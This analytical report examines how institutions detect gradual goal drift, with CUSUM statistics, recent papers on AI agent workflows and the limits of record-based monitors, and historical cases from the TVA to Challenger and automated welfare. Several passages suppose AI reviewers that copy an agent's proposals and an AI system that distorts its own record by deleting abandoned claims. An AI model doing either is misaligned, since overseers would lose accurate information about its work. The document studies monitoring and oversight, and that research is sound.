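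With noise included, the CUSUM detects the decline about four weeks sooner than the fixed limit, compared with 15 weeks sooner in the noise-free figures. Most of the improvement over the rolling comparison comes from fixing the reference, so an office would gain a great deal by doing that even with a crude test. The choice of test matters more when the decline is slower. At a tenth of the speed, the average detection time in Knoth's manual is about 62 weeks for the CUSUM and 96 for the fixed limit.

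Any such test sometimes raises false alarms. The statistical software company SAS publishes a standard table of how often they occur, and the middle column below comes from its figures for k = 0.5 and alarms in one direction only.

| Threshold h | Average weeks between false alarms | Alarm for the office's decline, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117.6 | Week 13 |
| 4 | 335.4 | Week 14 |
| 5 | 930.9 | Week 15 |
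| 6 | 2,553.1 | Week 16 |

At a threshold of h = 5, the office can expect one false alarm in about 18 years, or one in nine years if it also wants alarms for rises. Raising the threshold delays detection only a little and prevents many false alarms, which matters if the office watches more than one number. With 100 series, such as one for each region and group of claimants, a threshold of 5 would produce a false alarm about every nine weeks.

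CUSUM is slightly slower than the simple limit to catch large, sudden drops. For a drop of three standard deviations, it takes 2.6 weeks on average, against 2.0 for the simple limit. For a drop of one standard deviation, CUSUM takes 10 weeks and the simple limit takes 44. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often run both.

Suppose a manager resets the reference to the current level every quarter to keep targets realistic. The expected shortfall then climbs to 1.3 points by week 13 and returns to zero, so it never gets near the limit of three. A CUSUM that restarts with each new reference reaches only 3.6. Noise would still trigger the simple limit in about 18 per cent of quarters, compared with under 2 per cent if nothing were declining, and would trigger the CUSUM more often. But whoever investigated would find a fall of about a point since last quarter and might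 reasonably close the matter, even though the total fall would reach 15.6 points after three years.

The result depends on how the office does the reset. If it changes the reference but carries over the CUSUM's running total, the alarm comes in week 25 even without noise. If it updates the reference every week, it is making the rolling comparison again. Accountants face a similar choice when small errors carry over from one year to the next.

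### When every step passes and the whole fails

Many organisations have no measure of their purpose to chart, and rely on checking that each step follows its own rule. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how these checks can fail when several AI agents handle a case in turn. A compositional policy violation is a run in which every step satisfies its own policy but the run as a whole breaks the workflow's policy. More accurate step-level checks do not help, because no component is faulty.

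The main example is an insurer that must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions (significant departures from its guidelines). One component reads an application and flags four possible exceptions: an expired certificate, a mismatch between two addresses, an unclassified earlier loss and a discrepancy in floor area. Another component finds that the two addresses belong to the same property, which leaves three exceptions. The next component removes the earlier loss as a duplicate of a claim already on file, which leaves two. The floor-area discrepancy is within a 5 per cent tolerance, so it is removed too. Only the expired certificate remains, so the router does not escalate the application.

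Any one of those removals alone would have left three exceptions, enough for escalation. Whichever removal happens second takes the count below three, so an investigator looking for the step that went wrong will find a different one depending on the order in which the computer ran the components.

The example is not clear-cut, because if all three removals were correct, the application had only one material exception and the policy did not require escalation. Kurady and colleagues reply by separating corrections from judgement calls. Deleting a record that a glitch stored twice is a correction, since it has one right answer. Reasonable readers can disagree about whether a discrepancy is immaterial, however, and several such judgements together can decide whether a senior person sees the case. That distinction seems right, but someone has to apply it, and the duplicate loss could be either.

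Their other cases are simpler. An AI purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and it makes three purchases of $90. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit, and nothing keeps a running total. They call this a cumulative sum violation, which is unrelated to the CUSUM test. In another case, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of recent losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, but nothing repeats it after a later document adds $75,000.

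The case closest to goal drift concerns summaries. An application contains five facts that matter, and three components condense the file in turn. A checker compares each summary with the previous version and finds drifts of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, all within tolerance. Measured against the original application, the final file has drifted by 0.19, and only one of the five facts survives. A careful underwriter, the person who decides whether to accept the risk, reads that file and approves an application she would have referred if she had read the original. The checker is making a rolling comparison, which fails here for the same reason as in the benefits office.

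The repairs all return to the original evidence. The insurer can recount exceptions from the raw application, repeat the loss check before it issues a quote, or make the final decision again from the first version of the file. But if a component deletes an exception instead of marking it as removed, nobody can recount it later. If a language model decides what is "material" and a similar model checks the decision, both may make the same mistake. Repeating a decision from the original file can also cost nearly as much as making it without automation. Kurady and colleagues propose a detector design but report no trial of it, and they constructed the cases themselves.

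Their violations happen within a single run, whereas goal drift comes from changes to the procedure over months or years. In each of their examples, someone had also already written a rule for the total: three exceptions, $250 a day, or $250,000 of losses. Few institutions have such a rule for the combined effect of their process adjustments, which makes goal drift harder to catch. The benefits office would need to adopt one, perhaps that the share of eligible people it pays may not fall more than two percentage points below the reference without a decision by the legislature.

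### What a record cannot certify

Even with a rule for the whole, an auditor needs evidence that distinguishes a good outcome from a bad one, and an institution's own record may not contain it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this limit precisely for AI systems. The monitor in the paper can be any program or procedure that reaches its verdict from the system's record alone. It certifies the absence of drift if it answers "no drift" for all runs that kept to the authorised goal and no others.

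Suppose that two possible runs of a system leave exactly the same record, but the system kept to its goal in one and departed from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both runs, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, because they all receive the same input.

One example is a coding agent instructed to update a particular service, which it can reach only through an alias. The alias points to the right service in one run and to a different service in another. The agent's program, its inputs and every response it receives are identical in both runs. Authenticated information about what the alias points to would distinguish them, but it has to come from outside the record.

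At the benefits office, an eligible claimant who gives up leaves only an incomplete claim, and so does one who has found a job and no longer needs the supplement. If the two files are identical, reading them won't show which claimant gave up, but a phone call or a match with tax data might.

The proof is short and depends entirely on the premise that such a pair of runs can occur, which Li and colleagues say an auditor must show for the system in question. The result shows only that outside information is needed, so it does not by itself show that a human must supply it. Li and colleagues also claim that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise goals, but this is a claim about legitimacy, which the proof could not establish.

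*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives a numerical version. Half of an organisation's cases carry a flag, and auditors check only those. Errors affect 20 per cent of all cases until a new procedure cuts the rate among flagged cases to 10 per cent. The rate among unflagged cases may also fall to 10 per cent, or it may rise to 50 per cent. The overall error rate therefore either falls to 10 per cent or rises to 30 per cent, and the auditors see the same evidence either way. Whatever rule they use to decide which happened, their probabilities of being wrong in the two situations add up to one, so in at least one situation they will be wrong at least half the time.

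Agreement among reviewers may not help either. Wang models an AI agent that proposes decisions and three AI reviewers, each right 90 per cent of the time on its own. All three reviewers agree with the proposal on 69 per cent of tasks if they never copy it, and on 91 per cent if they copy it 80 per cent of the time. But this copying also raises the error rate of the majority decision from 3.5 to 9.6 per cent.

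Several narrower guarantees are still possible. Outside information can make a correct verdict possible again if it distinguishes every pair of runs that the record cannot. Statistical methods can provide guarantees for particular kinds of drift, given reliable reference data, a sound sampling plan and assumptions about the noise. For example, the CUSUM test guarantees an average detection delay and an average false-alarm rate for one measured quantity. A monitor can also give no verdict when the record is ambiguous.

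Predicting drift has a separate limit. Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, from the description of any given system, whether that system will keep its goal forever. They build a system that simulates a given computer program and changes its goal if the program stops. Predicting the change would mean predicting whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s. The result applies only to an unlimited future. In their setting, one can check any fixed period by simulating it, which suggests checking a system repeatedly instead of trying to approve it permanently.

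They also give a formula for how far apart the checks can be. Let p be the chance that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were, and let τ (tau) be the lowest acceptable chance that a whole stretch of steps is correct. The longest acceptable stretch is ln τ / ln p steps, rounded down. If p is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, that is 13 steps.

This formula could do harm if applied carelessly to goal drift. It assumes that the whole is correct if every step is correct, which is false in the benefits office. If the supervisor judges that 99.9 per cent of adjustments are correct by the standard for single adjustments, the formula allows 692 of them between checks. At five a week, that takes more than two and a half years, during which the share would fall by almost 14 points. Li and colleagues require the standard for a correct step to cover its irreversible consequences, but a loss of 0.02 points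 per adjustment would be easy to leave out.

### Simulated organisations that revise their own workflows

Wang's simulations test part of the worry that holding on to an old reference is a poor way to run an organisation that needs to learn. In each of 48 rounds, a team chose one of three workflows and used it on 4,096 tasks, half of one kind and half of another. A standard workflow made errors on 20 per cent of both kinds, and a broad one on 16 per cent of both. A specialised workflow made errors on 8 per cent of the first kind but 46 per cent of the second, an average of 27 per cent. In some runs, the specialised workflow's error rate on the second kind fell to 8 per cent before round 25, which made it the best of the three.

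The team did not know these rates. It could check up to 342 outputs in a typical round, and it chose the workflow with the lowest estimated error rate. Wang varied how long it kept the results of its checks, and ran each combination of conditions 128 times. The score is the net value per task: a completed task is worth 1, an error costs 3, and production and checking have small costs. These are the averages for a team that divided its checks equally between the two kinds of task:

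| Results the team kept | Stable conditions | Reversal before round 25 | Last eight rounds after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 0.452 | 0.583 | 0.712 |
| Previous eight rounds and the current one | 0.479 | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| All rounds | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.483 |

Keeping all past results worked best while conditions were stable, because each new check made the estimates more accurate. After the reversal it was by far the worst approach, because the old results took too long to average out. The team had 24 rounds of evidence that the specialised workflow made errors 27 per cent of the time. Even with new results averaging 8 per cent, the overall average would take 33 more rounds to fall to the broad workflow's 16 per cent, and the simulation had only 24 left. With the eight-round window, the average would fall that far in about six rounds.

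This is compatible with the case for a fixed reference, because Wang's teams discarded only old evidence about which workflow performed best and kept the same definition of good performance throughout. The quarterly update in the benefits office discarded the standard itself. An institution can safely discard evidence that telephone interviews used to work better than online forms, as long as it keeps its standard for how many eligible people it is supposed to pay.

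How the team divided its checks among the kinds of task also mattered, because the specialised workflow looked excellent on the first kind. Under stable conditions, and using only the current round's results, a team that spent 95 per cent of its checks on that kind chose a workflow worse than the standard one in 15.8 per cent of rounds. A team that divided its checks equally did so in 0.5 per cent of rounds.

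Wang also let some teams replace their method of checking every eight rounds. In one set of reversal runs with the eight-round window, these teams gained 0.0061 per task over a team that kept the equal division. But they also collected extra evidence while testing the alternatives. When Wang gave the same evidence to a team with a fixed method, the gain shrank to 0.0019, too small to distinguish from zero. The gain was clearer for teams that kept all their results. Still, there is some reason for caution about letting an institution revise how it evaluates itself, since part of the apparent benefit may come from collecting more evidence.

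In a separate model of audit frequency, an organisation sends batches of 32 tasks along one of two routes for 160 periods, and only audits reveal errors on the more valuable route. When that route had a stable error rate of 4 per cent, the organisation scored 0.880 per task without audits, and 0.861, 0.864 and 0.858 when it audited 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent of tasks. Auditing lowered the score because audits cost money and could not repair completed work, and the organisation had started with the right route, so audits could not lead it to a better one.

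The results changed when the error rate alternated between 4 and 25 per cent every 40 periods. An adaptive rule, which audited 40 per cent of tasks when the evidence was unclear and 2.5 per cent otherwise, beat a constant 10 per cent by 0.0086 per task. Another rule calculated the expected value of an audit and audited only when that value exceeded the cost. When it started with a confident estimate that errors were rare, it scored 0.567 under changing conditions, against 0.647 for the constant 10 per cent. An organisation that is confident errors are rare sees no reason to audit, and without audits it cannot find out that it is wrong.

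A real institution does not know in advance which situation it is in. Auditing looks wasteful in a stable year, so a manager who cuts it can point to real savings until conditions change. The size of the differences depends on the costs and error rates Wang chose, so the simulations are better evidence of how these mistakes arise than of how often any particular office should audit.

### What the models assume

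The drift arithmetic assumes that the office can measure how well it serves its purpose. The share of eligible people it pays is a good measure, but the office's own files cover only people who apply. If it used the share of applicants it pays instead, a harder form could improve the figure by discouraging people from applying. A statute with two conflicting aims would need more than one chart, and someone would have to decide how to weigh the aims. The reference must also change when the legislature lawfully amends the purpose, or the monitor will report a reform as drift. An alarm shows only that the share has fallen, so a surge of claims during a recession could also trigger one.

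The figures for false alarms assume that the noise has a known standard deviation, follows a normal distribution and is independent from week to week. If the true standard deviation is two points instead of one, the office's CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 27 weeks instead of every 931, according to the table from SAS. False alarms would also be more frequent if bad weeks tended to follow other bad weeks.

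Estimating the noise from a year in which the share was already declining causes the opposite problem. The decline spreads out the weekly figures, so their standard deviation is about 1.8 points. A limit of three standard deviations would then be 5.4 points, more than the whole year's fall of 5.2.

The models also assume an accurate and complete record. In Wang's model, teams can make poor choices about what to check, but each check gives a true answer and nobody deletes the results. An AI system that runs an office may decide which cases count as complete, which claims enter the sample and how long to keep the files. It could distort the measure without intending to deceive, for example by removing abandoned claims from a database to save space. A replay test has the same weakness, because it needs stored cases that the system could not have altered.

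## Historical cases: how long gradual change went unnoticed

The CUSUM test in the benefits office raises an alarm after about 15 weeks, but only because someone has chosen a measure, fixed a reference and recorded the figure every week. Few institutions have kept such records, so evidence of how long gradual change goes unnoticed in practice has to come from the small number of institutions whose history outsiders have reconstructed. In four of the five cases here, investigators or scholars concluded that an institution had moved a long way by small steps. In the fifth, many people suspected the same thing, but the best-known test found little sign of it.

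The dates involve some judgement, because gradual change seldom has a clear starting date and an engineer or a nurse may see the trouble years before anyone with the power to fix it does. The lags below end at public recognition, and a note marks cases where someone able to act probably understood the problem sooner.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and develop a poor region of the American South. A federal agency could easily have made enemies there, so its directors adopted a "grass-roots" policy of working through the region's existing institutions. In 1934 the TVA agreed to run its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their county agents.

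The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) from the inside in 1942 and 1943 and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. He found that the land-grant colleges running the TVA's agricultural programme had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers. The programme served those farmers well but did much less for tenants and Black farmers. The TVA's own agricultural staff then began to promote the colleges' interests within the agency. They resisted other federal programmes for soil conservation and poor farmers, and they helped to reverse a policy of keeping a broad strip of land around the new reservoirs in public ownership. Selznick called this cooptation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its policymaking to ward off a threat and gives up some control in return.

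No single first warning stands out. The TVA was in dispute with the federal Soil Conservation Service during the 1930s, so some officials elsewhere knew at least part of what was happening, but anyone could dismiss their complaints as a quarrel over jurisdiction. A simple comparison of the farmers in the programme with the farmers in the valley would probably have shown the imbalance at any point.

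Selznick did his fieldwork about eight years after the 1934 agreement and published his book 15 years after it. Even 15 years may understate how long the change went unnoticed by anyone who could act on it, because Selznick was a sociologist with no power to change the programme.

*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, questions whether this was a slow accommodation. It gives more weight to open conflict over the New Deal and to "ruthless domination". If one side won an open fight in the 1930s, the losers knew it at once, and there was little gradual change to detect.

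### O-rings and the Challenger accident

To bring space shuttle crews home safely, NASA required in a June 1977 document that most shuttle systems be "fail-safe", able to suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. The joints between the segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters therefore had two rubber O-rings, so that the second could hold back hot gas if the first failed, although nobody expected the gas to touch either ring.

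The Presidential Commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger traced warnings about the booster joint back to before the shuttle's first flight. On 2 September 1977 Glenn Eudy, a chief engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that the joint left clearance at the O-rings and that he preferred to correct the design. A pressure test that month showed the joint opening where the contractor, Thiokol, had predicted it would close. In January 1979 John Miller, another Marshall manager, called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable" in a memo to which the Commission found no reply.

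NASA kept flying the space shuttle and gradually accepted more damage to the O-rings that sealed its booster rocket joints. On the second flight, in November 1981, 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring burned away, and nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next launch. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center conceded that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the joint opened, and reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. The joint therefore no longer met the fail-safe standard, so NASA waived the standard in March 1983, less than a week before a launch.

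After more damage in February 1984, engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had held in the laboratory. Flights continued on that margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. It had never sealed, and gas had burned the backup ring too. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally held up flights until the problem was resolved or someone explained why it would not recur, but he waived it for every later flight.

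One of the process adjustments, a stronger leak check, made matters worse. To check a newly assembled joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings. NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because at lower pressure the putty in the joint could hide a leak. The higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, and during launch each hole could focus a jet of hot gas on the ring. Problems in the nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent of flights to 56 per cent after the first increase, and to 88 per cent at the highest pressure. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew of the side effect but kept the stronger check because it proved that the ring could seal.

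Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. This was four years and two months after the first damage in flight and more than eight years after Eudy's memo.

Many people had noticed the problem before then. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, repeats the Presidential Commission's conclusion that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. But such warnings did not reach those who made the launch decision, who the Commission found did not know the recent history of the O-rings. The tracking system also gave the wrong status for the problem. Thiokol had asked to close it in December 1985, while its engineers were still working on a repair, because Marshall wanted old items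 off the list. Mulloy rejected the request, but staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch.

The most useful signal that managers ignored was the temperature record. On the night before the launch, they compared the flights that had suffered damage, at joint temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit (12 to 24 Celsius), and saw no pattern. They left out the flights with no damage. The Commission included them and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer and on all four flights at 63 or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier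 flight.

The usual name for this process, the normalization of deviance, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group gets an unexpected result, finds a technical reason to accept it, and afterwards treats similar results as normal. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly gambled with lives. If she is right, an audit of their compliance with those procedures would have found little wrong.

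### The helicopters over northern Iraq

In April 1991 the United States and 12 other countries began Operation Provide Comfort, which delivered aid to Kurds in northern Iraq and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the sky above them. Officials designed cautious rules for its pilots, to slow an encounter down while someone checked the aircraft. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a pilot who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report it to a command officer aboard an AWACS, a large radar plane.

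Several safeguards weakened over the same period. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) describes how, after the mission changed in September 1991, commanders abolished the post that linked the army's helicopters with the air force and never updated the operations plan. Fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered. Helicopters went to Zakhu, a town near the zone's edge, so often that they received an official exception, but nobody told the fighter pilots about it.

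The AWACS crews were supposed to hand each aircraft from one controller to another as it entered the zone. They stopped doing this for the helicopters, which usually stayed near the boundary, and no written procedure covered the case. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for traffic outside the zone. Someone had presented this to the operation's commander as a safety measure, because the helicopters' radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment. Other helicopter pilots told GAO that they routinely used the wrong identification code inside the zone and that nobody had ever corrected them.

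The first recorded warning came from helicopter pilots, who later testified that in October 1993 they had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and that the two groups urgently needed a way to talk to each other. Commanders did notice a different problem, poor discipline among the fighter pilots. They held a safety meeting in late February or early March 1994 after a string of close calls. Around the second week of April, they reminded the F-15 detachment of the rules because two of its pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept.

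On 14 April 1994 two F-15 pilots mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An investigation board reported within six weeks. The shootdown came two years and seven months after the reorganisation of September 1991 and six months after the helicopter pilots' complaint, the signal that commanders had but did not act on.

The operation had two safeguards that might have caught the problem sooner. Its commander observed operations himself, flying as a passenger in the helicopters and as a pilot with an F-16 squadron. He saw that the F-16 pilots had the helicopters' schedule and assumed that everyone did. But the head of that squadron had made a special effort to get it because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron had not, so the commander saw only the part of his force where coordination worked.

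The second safeguard addressed drift directly. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, planners expected a gap to open between how AWACS crews trained in the United States and how they worked over Iraq, so experienced staff flew with each new crew on its first mission. These "shadow" staff were aboard on 14 April, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to read and take a nap. They might have missed the problem even at their posts, because their job was to teach newcomers how people really did things there. This kind of safeguard passes on local practice without checking it against the written rules.

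Snook, an army officer and scholar of organisations, called the underlying process practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". This is narrower than goal drift, which can happen even when staff follow the written procedure. In the Iraq case, an inspector comparing practice with the written rules could have found the wrong codes, but would have passed the exception for helicopters because it was official.

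Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, points out that departures from procedure are also sometimes necessary. An inspector who reported every departure would make the important ones harder to notice. Keeping the helicopters with one controller saved work and seemed safe until the day they flew much deeper into the zone than usual.

A rival explanation relies less on drift and more on the two pilots' conduct. The operation's air director told GAO that the pilots had lacked training and discipline. The task force commander thought they had rushed, partly because F-16s, whose pilots had scored all the recent kills, were due 10 to 15 minutes later. Both explanations can be true, since the looser procedures mattered most when someone was in a hurry.

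### Mid Staffordshire

The Mid Staffordshire trust, part of England's National Health Service, ran Stafford Hospital, and its purpose was to care for local people. In the mid-2000s its board also wanted to become a foundation trust, which brought more independence and required sound finances. It set out to save £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 posts. Emergency staff were under pressure to meet the national target of treating patients and moving them on within four hours, and receptionists with no clinical training made the first assessment of arriving patients. Each saving had a reason, and the board could track money and waiting times much more easily than whether anyone had helped a patient to eat or wash.

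Robert Francis, a barrister who led two inquiries into the trust, listed many early warnings in his second report, published in 2013. One of the plainest was a hospital guide published in April 2007, which reported that the trust's deaths for 2005–06 were 27 per cent above the number expected. Managers suspected that clerks had recorded diagnoses badly. This was possible, because such figures depend heavily on how diagnoses are recorded, but the suspicion led the trust to spend its effort on the statistic and too little on the wards. Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, granted the trust foundation status in February 2008. The following month another regulator, the Healthcare Commission, began investigating the death rates, and it published a damning report in March 2009.

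Francis's first inquiry took January 2005 as its starting point. The investigation opened about three years later, when someone able to act had clearly begun to take the problem seriously, and the report came out in 2009, a little over four years after the starting point. People outside the trust recognised the problem. Statisticians produced the death rates, and relatives collected evidence of poor care and campaigned for an inquiry. Julie Bailey, the most prominent of the relatives, founded Cure the NHS after her mother died at the hospital in 2007. The board had received similar complaints for years.

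The statistics were good enough to justify an investigation, but they could not show how many deaths better care would have prevented, so Francis declined to endorse the range of 400 to 1,200 needless deaths that newspapers reported.

### A suspicion that did not hold up

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities, and from the 1990s some became commercial companies. In Bolivia, a charity's lending programme became a bank, BancoSol, in 1992. People in the field feared that a lender with shareholders would gradually leave its poorest clients behind as it made slightly larger loans, which cost less to manage per dollar lent, and turned to customers in towns. They called this "mission drift".

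As early as 2001, Robert Christen reported in *Commercialization and Mission Drift* that commercial lenders in Latin America made larger loans. He cautioned that this could have causes other than mission drift, such as clients whose businesses had grown. The suspicion of drift still spread, and it reached the wider public in 2007, when a share sale by the Mexican lender Compartamos earned large profits for its early investors while its borrowers paid very high interest.

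Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm then tested the idea in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), using 11 years of data on several hundred lenders in many countries. They found none of the expected signs of drift in the industry as a whole. Average loans had not grown, and lenders had not moved from group loans to individual ones or from villages to towns. But lenders with higher profits per client tended to make larger loans, as did lenders with higher costs. So the pressure people feared was real, but greater efficiency could offset it.

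The industry as a whole, then, had not drifted, so there was no detection lag to measure. There was a different kind of delay, because a plausible story circulated without a broad check for the nine years between Christen's paper and this test. People neglected the dull but available loan records of ordinary lenders that never made the news.

The result is limited because the data came from lenders that had sought a rating from a specialist agency, and these may be better run than most. Loan size is also a rough guide to poverty. An industry average can stay flat while some members drift badly, so the result does not show that Compartamos or any other single lender avoided drift. Still, the case is a warning to anyone who audits an institution for drift, because a motive, a mechanism and one scandalous example had persuaded many people of a trend that the data did not show.

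### What set off recognition

| Case | Start of the change | First clear warning | Public recognition | Detection lag | What set off recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority | 1934 | Disputes with another agency, 1930s | 1949 | About 15 years | Scholarship |
| Challenger | November 1981 | September 1977, about the design | January 1986 | 4 years 2 months | Fatal accident |
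| Northern Iraq | September 1991 | October 1993 | April 1994 | 2 years 7 months | Fatal accident |
| Mid Staffordshire | About January 2005 | By April 2007 | March 2009 | About 4 years | Death statistics and relatives' complaints |
| Microfinance | No general drift found | 2001 | Tested in 2010 | None | Scholarship, which contradicted the suspicion |

Neither routine internal review nor litigation prompted people to recognize the drift in any of the four cases, though litigation mattered a good deal for some automated welfare systems, such as Michigan's.

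Before each shuttle launch, NASA and its contractors held flight readiness reviews at several levels, and the O-rings came up repeatedly. The problem was that the formal safety procedure used a rolling comparison. Mulloy told the Commission that a launch constraint required reviewers to check whether the latest observation "is within our experience base". Every damaged ring they accepted enlarged that base, so the next damaged ring was more likely to fall inside it. NASA also had a fixed reference, the fail-safe standard of 1977. Checking against this standard did flag the joint in December 1982, but officials waived the requirement within four months.

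In northern Iraq, commanders met representatives of the flying units twice a week. They dealt with incidents one at a time, and GAO's account suggests they saw most of them as signs of poor pilot discipline. The Mid Staffordshire board reviewed the aspects of hospital performance that it measured.

The people closest to the work usually noticed first: engineers who handled burned O-rings, helicopter pilots whose instruments showed that a fighter had locked on, and relatives at patients' bedsides. Much of the delay at NASA and in Staffordshire came after their warnings, which failed to reach or persuade anyone who could act on them. An institution that hands front-line work to an AI system may therefore lose its earliest observers and its informal vetoes, though the system might also report every anomaly to senior leaders without an employee's fear of being fired.

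Gradual change went unnoticed longest in the cases where nobody died. An accident forces even a badly monitored institution to examine itself. Nothing forces a similar review when a farm programme favours the better-off or when eligible claimants quietly give up on a benefits office. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that change in an office would typically be noticed within two or three years, as it was in northern Iraq.

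### Missing cases and hindsight

All four lags come from institutions whose drift someone eventually noticed. Drift that nobody has noticed appears in no inquiry report, and its lag is still growing, so the average of the known lags can be far too low. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone notices an institution's drift. The true average lag is then 20 years, but a historian who looks ten years after the drift began will know of only 40 per cent of the cases, with an average lag of about five years. The figures in the table, mostly under five years, are therefore consistent with most drift lasting for decades.

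The sample also leaves out drift that was caught early, which biases it the other way. When a supervisor notices after three months that a new form is putting people off and withdraws it, nobody holds an inquiry or writes a book. Routine review may well catch a great deal of drift this way and leave no trace in the literature. It caught none of these four cases, but that is weak evidence about how often it works. The cases are more useful for understanding how review fails, because the inquiries recorded in detail what reviewers saw and how they reasoned.

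Defenders of the people involved also argue that hindsight turns scattered events into a trend. The O-ring record gives this some support. After the damage of November 1981, the next six flights from which NASA recovered the boosters showed no damage to the joints between segments. Someone looking for a trend at the end of 1983 would have seen one bad result followed by two good years. Damage then became more frequent, appearing on six of the next 15 flights, and gas began to get past the primary rings. But the depth of the damage in those joints, the simplest measure of severity, never exceeded the 0.053 inches of November 1981. The alarming 0.171 inches came from a nozzle joint, where engineers believed the backup ring was more dependable.

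Investigators of the helicopter shootdown in northern Iraq faced a similar temptation. Leveson and colleagues report that, by one official's count, the investigators identified more than 130 mistakes. Nobody made a comparable count for a day when no helicopter was lost, so it is impossible to tell how unusual that number was. GAO found it hard to say whether the outcome would have been different if the F-15 pilots had contacted the command officer as the rules required.

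Documents written before the outcome are the best answer to the charge of hindsight. In the Challenger case, Miller's 1979 memo and the fail-safe standard did not depend on knowing the outcome, and neither did the published death rates for Stafford. The TVA case is more open to the charge, because Selznick chose which developments to connect after they had happened, and another scholar could connect them differently. Experimenters can avoid the problem by fixing the size of each step in advance, but they cannot reproduce years of work in a real organisation. Mersland and Strøm came closest to combining a test set in advance with evidence from real organisations. They asked what drift would look like in loan records and then checked a whole industry, including lenders that nobody had accused.

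## Case studies of automated welfare administration

Mersland and Strøm compared several hundred lenders, but the closest equivalent study of automated welfare covers only six systems. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) traces these systems through state and county records, asking when they mainly help people, when they mainly police them, and how that balance shifts over time. Many welfare agencies have to do both. For example, the office that pays unemployment benefits also looks for fraudulent claims.

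For each system, he picked two or three dated moments, such as its launch, an audit or a court ruling, and rated the system on six parameters at each one.

| Parameter | Possible ratings |
|---|---|
| Declared and actual function | They match, partly diverge or are opposites |
| Appeals | 0: none, or only on paper; 1: they exist, but the claimant carries the burden; 2: they work, and penalties wait for the result; 3: they work, and the state bears the cost of errors |
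| Place in law | 0: internal practice; 1: regulation; 2: a statute ties people's entitlements to the algorithm |
| Human oversight | 0: none, or only nominal; 1: a person reviews the algorithm's decision; 2: a person decides, with the algorithm as an aid |
| Main performance measure | Control (money saved, violations found), support (people reached, harm prevented) or a mixture |
| Cost of a false alarm | The state bears it, the claimant bears it, or they share it |

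The 84 ratings are based on 52 documents. Dedyaev counts 14 moments, but his list of cases shows 13. He did all the coding himself, so there is no second set of ratings to show where a reasonable person might have disagreed.

He explains the shifts with what he calls an institutional ratchet. An agency can count the money it saved and the violations it found within one budget year, and a politician can announce the total. Prevented harm is much harder to count, because nobody can identify the family that would have lost its home. Budget pressure therefore keeps moving agencies towards control and seldom moves them back towards support. Software makes the shift harder to reverse, since a caseworker can soften a rule for one person but cannot rewrite the code. A return to support then requires a court ruling, new legislation or a scandal.

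| System | What it does | Change Dedyaev found |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, unemployment benefit | Finds and penalises fraud | Towards control, then forced part of the way back |
| New York, unemployment benefit | Scores applications for signs of fraud | Towards control |
| Illinois, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) | Assigns a health plan to people who do not choose one | Towards control, through a firmer place in law |
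| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare | Scores the risk to children | None |
| Washington State, foster care | Directs help to young people leaving care | None towards control; the legislature reinforced support |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness | Finds people likely to lose their homes and offers help | None |

Three of the six systems moved towards control, which is weak evidence for Dedyaev's claim that such drift is "routine". He also chose each system to illustrate a particular part of the ratchet. Michigan, for instance, was his case of drift with forced reversal. A sample chosen this way can show how a ratchet might work, but it can't show how common ratchets are.

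### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

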